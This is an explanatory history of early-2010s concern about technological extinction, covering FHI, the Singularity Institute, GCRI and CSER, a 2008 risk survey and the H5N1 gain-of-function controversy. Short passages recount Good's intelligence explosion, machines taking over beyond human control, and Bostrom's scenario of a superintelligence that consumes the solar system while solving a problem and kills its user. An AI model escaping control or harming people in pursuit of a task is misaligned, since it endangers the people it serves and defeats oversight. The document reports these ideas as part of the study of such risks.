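# Public concern about human extinction from technology in the early 2010s, and the research institutes founded to study it

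## Existential risk and the technologies feared before 2005

Human extinction by technology means people wiping out their own species with something they have made, such as a weapon, an engineered organism or a machine they cannot control. Nuclear war aside, only a few specialists paid attention to the subject until about 2012. Over the next two years it reached newspapers, opinion surveys and universities, and academics and donors set up institutes to study it, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, announced in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston, launched in 2014. Evidence about what the public believed, what the press printed or what researchers and donors did is often poor evidence about the other two.

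Most of the ideas behind these institutes were in print by 2005, and some were much older, appearing first in the work of novelists. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace them to Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills nearly everyone, and to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about self-improving machines ending the human race. They credit H. G. Wells with the idea of atomic weapons.

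### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable if the victims can recover, terminal if they can't), and classed existential risks as global and terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

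Besides extinction, Bostrom counted a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a repressive world government stable enough to last forever. The definition therefore depends on a view of humanity's potential, and Bostrom's own view was unusual, since he hoped for a "posthuman" future of greatly enhanced minds. People who do not share that hope can still use the term, but they will count different outcomes as existential catastrophes. If machines replaced people and flourished, for instance, they could be seen as humanity's heirs or as the result of a catastrophe. The definition leaves this open because it covers intelligent life from Earth and does not mention *Homo sapiens*.

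Global catastrophic risk is a wider and vaguer term than existential risk. It means a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. There is no agreed threshold, but *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan illustrates the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential risk. One team of modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimates that the smoke and failed harvests could kill more than 2 billion people, though another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. On the higher estimate, the war would be a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above. But Bostrom used it as his example of something that is not an existential risk, since it would not permanently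 destroy humanity's potential.

### Three feared technologies

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) grouped robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines together because all of them could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one replicator can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy worried that the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or even one person.

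The classic statement of the fear of machines that outthink people is a paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is now usually called a superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. But the argument alone does not establish that an explosion would follow, because the chain may slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

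Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out that condition. He also found that Good had changed his mind by 1998. In a biographical note written that year for an award ceremony, but not read out there, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already complained, in *The coming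 technological singularity*, that Good did not pursue the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a scenario Bostrom described in 2002, a superintelligence kills without hostility. Someone gives it a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

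Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines, and it has little in common with the nanomaterials now on sale. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described its promise but also warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as "grey goo", though Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), thought "global ecophagy" was more accurate. By then the worry had shifted from accident to malice. Bostrom listed several ways for careful engineers to prevent an accident, such as making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but an attacker could leave the safeguards out. In his rough ranking of routes to sudden extinction, he put deliberate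 misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war, and accidental grey goo sixth. Nobody had built such a machine, and around 1990 physicists had persuaded Joy that the technology might never work. He changed his mind in 1999, when he heard that molecular electronics had become practical, and judged the breakthrough to self-copying "assemblers" quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time.

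Engineered disease was the least speculative of these fears, because laboratories could already alter viruses. Bostrom's main example was an Australian experiment in which researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, as pest control, produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the work quickly appeared in the open literature. Joy feared a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a bereaved biologist releases a contagion in revenge. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached, which is far more than even a terrible epidemic would do. Experts disagree about how likely an engineered pathogen is to do this. ÓhÉigeartaigh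 cites one judgement of "extremely low" and another as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that societies would agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that the new case was harder, because companies rather than government laboratories were developing these technologies, and inspections would conflict with trade secrets and privacy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimistic forecasts had first worried Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and argued for the milder remedy of ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000).

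### Rees's fifty-fifty

Three years after Joy's essay, the Cambridge astrophysicist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* (2003), titled *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He put the odds that present civilisation on Earth would survive to the end of the twenty-first century at no better than fifty-fifty, which is probably the best-known estimate on the subject. More broadly, he wrote in a passage that Beard and Bronson quote, floods, earthquakes and pestilence did the worst damage through most of history, but human beings brought the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century on themselves.

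Rees's estimate of even odds is for the survival of civilisation. People often repeat it as the odds of human extinction, which is understandable because the book's subtitle asks whether the human race will survive the century. By Rees's measure, civilisation would not have survived a collapse that left a hundred million farmers and no cities, but humanity would be nowhere near extinct. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if the survivors' descendants never recovered.

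Other estimates are not directly comparable with his, which was about civilisation. Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie as putting the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster, which includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction, below 25 percent. He called his figure a subjective opinion, and the others are subjective too, since there is no record of past human extinctions from which to work out a rate.

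### The atomic scientists

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and Edward Teller, who had done the original calculation, later ruled it out entirely. Bostrom nonetheless calls the test the first man-made existential risk because, in his view, a risk depends on what people know at the time, even if it later turns out that nothing could have gone wrong.

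Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, began organising in Chicago. They helped produce the Franck report of June 1945, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. They then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They believed that politicians would behave responsibly only under public pressure, so they set out to educate the public. Many of them also helped establish a separate federation in Washington to influence politicians directly.

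The *Bulletin*'s best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, which the artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of a Manhattan Project physicist, drew for the cover in 1947. The hands began at seven minutes to midnight, which stands for catastrophe. The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and they reached two in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. They went back to 17 with the end of the Cold War, and stood at nine when Joy was writing in 2000. The setting is an editorial judgement about the state of the world and can't be converted into a probability.

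In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with vital groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They are sympathetic to the conferences (Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when the chapter appeared), and treaties have many causes. But the Nobel committee took a similar view and gave Rotblat and Pugwash the Peace Prize in 1995.

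Joy wanted to apply the atomic scientists' approach to the new technologies. He suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which already worked with Pugwash, should widen that work to cover them, while lamenting that Pugwash itself had begun "roughly 15 years too late". The atomic scientists understood one existing weapon better than anyone, and they used that authority to press for arms control. The later institutes instead started from an outcome, extinction or global catastrophe, and studied everything that might cause it, including technologies that did not exist yet. When the University of Cambridge announced CSER in 2012, the proposed subjects included biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence, and the founders were a philosopher, an astrophysicist and a software engineer.

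Bostrom's 2002 paper contains much of the case for grouping such different dangers together. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, whatever caused it. Some arguments also apply to every cause. One possible reason we see no trace of other civilisations is that technological species tend to destroy themselves, which would be bad news whichever technology was responsible. Listing the dangers together also lets researchers check whether the most familiar one is the largest.

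Warnings about superintelligence in 2002 carried less authority than a physicist's warnings about nuclear weapons in 1945, because they rested on a thought experiment rather than an event like Hiroshima. In 2012 Huw Price, the philosopher among CSER's founders, conceded that some of these ideas still seemed like science fiction, and he thought this would be dangerous if it kept serious people from examining them. Bostrom had been surprised at how little systematic work there was, which he attributed to the novelty of the technologies, the number of disciplines involved and a dislike of thinking about something so depressing. Most of the existing work was by individual writers, including Isaac Asimov in *A Choice of Catastrophes* and Leslie in his 1996 book. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

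## The first research groups, 2002 to 2011

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, provided the money for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford, heard from a colleague that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom says there was no single turning point in persuading Martin, though people at the institute later told a story about a dinner at which Bostrom won him over. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, to found what is now the Oxford Martin School. A small part of it went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years.

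### Enhancement pays the bills

In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom. One was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who, like Bostrom, was a transhumanist, meaning someone who hopes that technology will radically improve human bodies and minds. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is the fullest account of the institute's work and finances, though he warns that it is one insider's perspective.

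FHI's first major project had little to do with extinction. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded a study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve memory and thinking. The researchers wrote the papers their funder expected and tried to protect some time for the questions that interested them more. Outside academics sat on the appointment panels, so even new recruits had to do work that other departments would recognise. FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants, so the totals are a poor guide to how much research it did on extinction.

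The Martin School gave FHI £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, an average of less than £200,000 a year. It gave another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a new programme on the impacts of future technology, and a private donor added £225,000. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, presumably because the second grant went to the programme, which Bostrom also directed from the same offices. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put the annual budget by then at about £700,000, enough for 12 staff. Beckstead, who worked at FHI himself, also reported that more than 80 percent of the money came from two large projects and that most researchers still faced "fairly substantial constraints" from the institutions paying them.

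Some early work on extinction examined how to reason about events that have never happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than that probability. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. Nobody knows how dangerous the accelerator is if this calculation is one of the faulty ones, so the calculation alone can't justify confidence that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. The three applied this argument to published safety assessments of accelerators and found them somewhat flawed.

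In 2010 Bostrom, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described a different bias, which they called the "anthropic shadow". People can never find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, so the absence of such catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The 2008 conference

In July 2008 FHI held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Bostrom thought it might be the first to cover the whole range of such risks. The conference also launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays that he edited with Ćirković, with a foreword by Rees. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the American magazine *Reason*, described a "small, and rather dapper audience" for the opening lecture. FHI paid his travel expenses.

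The talks covered comets, the 1918 influenza, nuclear terrorism and insurance, among other subjects. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither would cause human extinction, whereas self-improving AI and molecular nanotechnology might. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, gave the talk on AI. He said a machine running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and could rewrite its own code. He considered such a machine essentially inevitable, because nobody can control the spread of computers, and thought people would get only one chance to make it friendly. He mainly recommended supporting a great deal of mathematical research on how to do that. Bailey called this "somewhat self-serving", since Yudkowsky's own institute wanted to do such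 research.

Many of the participants stayed for a policy workshop the next day. The Future of Humanity Institute's record of that workshop, *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), includes the idea of an international process for assessing new biotechnologies that could make biological weapons easier to design.

### Nineteen percent

During the conference, Sandberg and Bostrom passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The respondents were mainly academics who each specialised in one of the risks. Their median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19 percent (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The medians for each cause were as follows.

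| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
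| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

For AI, the median estimate was 5 percent for a billion deaths and also 5 percent for extinction, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction was one hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. The medians in the extinction column add up to about 17.6 percent, but this sum need not match the overall estimate of 19 percent, because nuclear wars also count among all wars, the list omits other possible causes such as asteroids, and the medians of separate questions can't simply be added.

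Respondents disagreed about what governments should do about the technologies that worried them most. Some proposed no funding for nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first. Respondents showed more interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and several argued for nuclear disarmament.

The survey is very weak evidence about the real chance of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people had answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also warned of availability bias, where people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and of unpacking bias, where a danger seems more likely once it is split into specific cases, as it was in the questionnaire.

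The bigger problem is that people who don't take human extinction seriously as a subject do not usually attend a four-day conference about it. The answers were also not independent, because participants had been listening to the same talks and to one another. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) make this complaint about conference surveys in general in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Averaging many guesses improves them only if the errors differ from person to person and so tend to cancel out, whereas a bias that everyone shares remains in the average.

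A more recent case suggests how much a self-selected audience can differ from other experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares attendees at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Both groups answered nearly the same question, about the probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Before the event, the audience's median was in the 40 to 60 percent band, while the researchers' was 5 percent. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the wording differed slightly and AI advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

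Sandberg had doubts about this kind of exercise from the start. In a blog post four days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), he wrote that simply asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and "mixing up probability with concern". The survey is decent evidence of what people in that room were concerned about, and they ranked AI and nanotechnology weapons above nuclear war. But people soon began quoting the 19 percent figure without its warnings. For example, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a paper that estimates humanity's remaining time from the number of people who have lived so far, gives the figure only as the finding of "a study", next to Rees's fifty-fifty estimate, which it misreports as a probability of human extinction.

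### The chapter that outgrew its book

Although AI tied for first place in the 2008 survey, it was not yet a core part of FHI's academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI soon got out of hand, as Sandberg puts it, because the dangers of a self-improving machine raised more questions than Bostrom had expected. It eventually became the whole book, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on cognitive enhancement. The subject still interested academics and the public, but FHI's researchers had decided that it would matter much less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

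In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly about AI, and passed an early manuscript of Bostrom's book around the participants. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there, so at least one person trying to build very capable machines heard these arguments early. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. A private donor, Alexander Tamas, paid for Dewey's post, and by 2014 Dewey and Bostrom were the only researchers who could work almost entirely on what they thought most important.

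It is hard to say how much of this turn was a response to progress in AI. Ough connects it with the end of an "AI winter", a long period of stagnation in the field. Sandberg, who was there, gives more weight to what Bostrom found while writing. The survey fits Sandberg's account better, since it shows that the people around FHI were already worried about superintelligence in 2008. Between 2009 and 2012, FHI increased the share of its time and money that it spent on the subject.

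### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, five years before FHI was founded. He had left high school to teach himself, and worked outside academia. His aim was "Friendly" AI, a machine whose designers could prove it was safe.

The institute was tiny for several years. *SIAI* (2011), an examination of its tax filings by someone with no connection to it, shows that it paid Yudkowsky research grants from 2002 and had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It later attracted large donors, three of whom gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, a serious loss because its reserves could not cover a year's running costs. The examiner started as a possible donor and was persuaded to give, so the favourable comments on the institute's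 management deserve some caution, but the figures come from the filings.

By early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) on a conversation with the institute's staff. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and another researcher, Anna Salamon, $36,000, while some visiting fellows received only room and board. The institute's total spending was more than FHI's average yearly grant from the Martin School at the exchange rate of the time, but FHI had other income too, so the two organizations were operating on roughly the same scale.

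The institute spent much of the money on outreach. With Kurzweil and Thiel, it started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. This annual conference on the future of technology made a surplus by 2010. *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science* all covered it, so these ideas had received some press attention before 2012, though the summit was about the promise of new technology as well as the danger. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to think rationally. They appeared first on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog begun in 2006 that FHI counted as part of its own outreach, and then on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it in 2009.

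The institute published less research, much of it as talks and conference papers. In 2009 these included Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" and several papers on machine ethics. The staff told GiveWell in 2011 that part of their job was "evangelism", to prepare for a team that would one day build a friendly AI. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Krakovna's slides from about 2014, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, list a more mathematical programme under MIRI's new director, Luke Muehlhauser. One of its problems was how a machine that rewrites itself could verify that the new version would keep the old one's goals.

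The people at FHI and the Singularity Institute knew each other well, so their agreement that AI was dangerous was not fully independent. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg had all belonged to the same online transhumanist community, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### Three smaller groups

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology. At the 2008 conference they described desktop "nanofactories" that would turn simple raw materials into almost any product, including weapons far more powerful than existing ones. They feared that such weapons would give an advantage to whichever side struck first. Phoenix wanted urgent research into whether attack or defence would be stronger. He suspected attack would be, because there are more ways to destroy things than to protect them. Both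 men expected the technology within a couple of decades. By about 2014 nobody had built a nanofactory, and Krakovna listed the centre among the "less active" organisations.

The Lifeboat Foundation is on the same list, which describes its recent papers as "few and irrelevant". It was better at drawing attention to other people's work. In KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation names James Martin 2007 Guardian Award Winner* (2007), the foundation's president, Eric Klien, explained that the award went each year to a respected scientist or public figure who had warned of future dangers. The foundation chose Martin because of FHI's research.

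Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. It had no central office, and its people worked mostly from New York, San Francisco and Washington. They had links with the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for people who study hazards, and they spent more time than the Singularity Institute on dangers that already existed. One early project studied how nuclear war between the United States and Russia could start by mistake. Baum and Barrett used a fault tree, a safety engineering method in which analysts start with the failure and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it, such as a false alarm that nobody corrects in time.

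GCRI also studied how catastrophes might interact. Suppose countries were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and then a war or pandemic stopped them. Temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still struggling to recover from the first disaster. A researcher who studied either danger separately could easily miss this. Beard and colleagues criticize most attempts to quantify existential risk, but they single out Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as a good example.

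## Engineered flu and nanotechnology, 2011 to 2014

Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction. In 2020 Toby Ord, one of FHI's early researchers, put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 3 percent, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*. His table of estimates has no separate row for nanotechnology. One person's estimates don't prove that the whole field changed its mind, but there were good reasons to. In 2011 virologists made a flu virus that frightened other biologists, while nobody came close to building a machine that copies itself atom by atom.

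### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed roughly 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version contagious among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Such work became known as gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties.

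The US government had paid for the research, and its advisers might have seen the problem sooner. Robert Webster, a virologist on an expert panel that had considered such work, said the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that the danger of deliberate misuse "didn't really surface". The microbiologist Paul Keim said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that this danger should have come up. Keim chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the government. The board reviewed both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011.

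On 20 December the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced the outcome in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board wanted *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and other details because someone who wished to do harm might use them to repeat the experiments (NIH, 2012). Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but the pause lasted a year.

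The board reversed its position after meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, but 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The government approved publication on 20 April. Officials considered the findings useful and thought they posed little risk to national security, Medical Xpress (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The voluntary pause ended in January 2013 and NIH reopened funding the next month, according to a timeline by the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Laboratories in China and Maryland soon published similar work on other bird flu strains.

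### The Cambridge Working Group

Until the summer of 2014, the debate was mostly about what a terrorist might learn from a scientific paper. It then turned to accidents, because the public learned that US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, H5N1 and smallpox in quick succession. In the same weeks, NIH let go 11 members of the advisory board, which it had not convened for two years. A day later, a new group appeared online with 18 supporters, several of them former board members (Avian Flu Diary, 2014).

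In a statement dated 14 July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) said that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that newly created strains raised "grave new concerns". Infections were far rarer than these incidents. The group wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and looked for safer alternatives. It was named after Cambridge, Massachusetts, where its founders drafted the statement at Harvard, and had no connection with CSER in England.

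Its best-known members were the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. The new risk research units had little to do with the campaign, even though CSER had listed biotechnology among its subjects. Almost all the pressure and the resistance came from people who already worked on infectious disease. Supporters of the experiments formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, but the two groups overlapped. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall wrote that they had both signed the Cambridge statement. Imperiale had also signed the rival statement, and neither supported a moratorium.

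On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily during the pause. The measure covered perhaps 18 NIH projects and did not apply to routine surveillance or vaccine development.

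### From 2,000 deaths to once in 33 billion years

Two months later, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre in Baltimore, tried to quantify the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They defined risk as insurers do, as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences.

Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, reported four accidental infections among staff. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives about a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. In models of how flu spreads, the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works on engineered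 flu.

The second half of the calculation is the death toll. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that the new virus would kill from 1 percent of those infected, if it had become much milder, to 60 percent, if it stayed as deadly as H5N1 seemed to be. That gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from their inputs, and others have copied that range, including *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis. Multiplying the death toll by the chance of a pandemic gives an average of between about 2,000 and well over a million deaths per laboratory-year, although in nearly every year nobody would die.

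Even the worst case would leave more than three-quarters of humanity alive. The critics were describing a global catastrophe, as Bostrom and others had defined the term, and did not claim it would be anything worse.

In January 2015 Fouchier reworked the calculation for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, starting from the same official records. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate of less than one viral infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided that by 10 for precautions such as airtight cabinets and staff who always handled animals in pairs. He reduced it again because the staff were vaccinated (65 percent effective) and would take antiviral drugs after any exposure (80 percent effective). With ten people in the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

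He then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread, dividing it by 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. By this calculation, an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this "negligible" and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

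Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to the starting point. Even if no accident has happened in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate may be higher than one in 2,044. The usual statistical upper limit is three divided by the number of years, or about 0.15 percent a year here, which is not far below the figure they had originally used. They also called the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Based on clinical data, they thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected person perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

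Without those three round numbers, Fouchier's own method gives an escape about once in 330,000 years. His precautions also protect only the people in his laboratory. Airtight cabinets would not have prevented three accidents then in the news at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless.

The critics had the stronger argument. Fouchier was right that an average over all laboratories overstates the risk from a very careful one, and nobody knew how deadly his virus would be in people. But his figure was once in 33 billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had warned about such tiny estimates in connection with particle accelerators, because a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than the event itself. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later put the annual chance of a pandemic from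 such an accident in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. That range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for a single laboratory, but a far higher one than Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* multiplied the Gryphon range by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries.

### What the experiments were for

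Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to find genetic changes that would give warning of a pandemic. Health agencies that knew which changes helped bird flu spread between mammals could look for them in samples from birds and patients and start preparing vaccines early. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* also describes this rationale. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in viruses there, which is some evidence that agencies used the results. Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because flu pandemics had arisen about every 30 years over the past century.

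That last point is probably true, but it doesn't help much unless the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that it had. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The 2009 virus, which killed more than 100,000 people, lacked one of the changes that experts had treated as a warning sign, so a watch list based on such changes might have led them to the wrong virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that, since any research may have unexpected benefits, defenders should compare this work with what the same money would achieve if spent on safer flu research, better surveillance or new vaccines.

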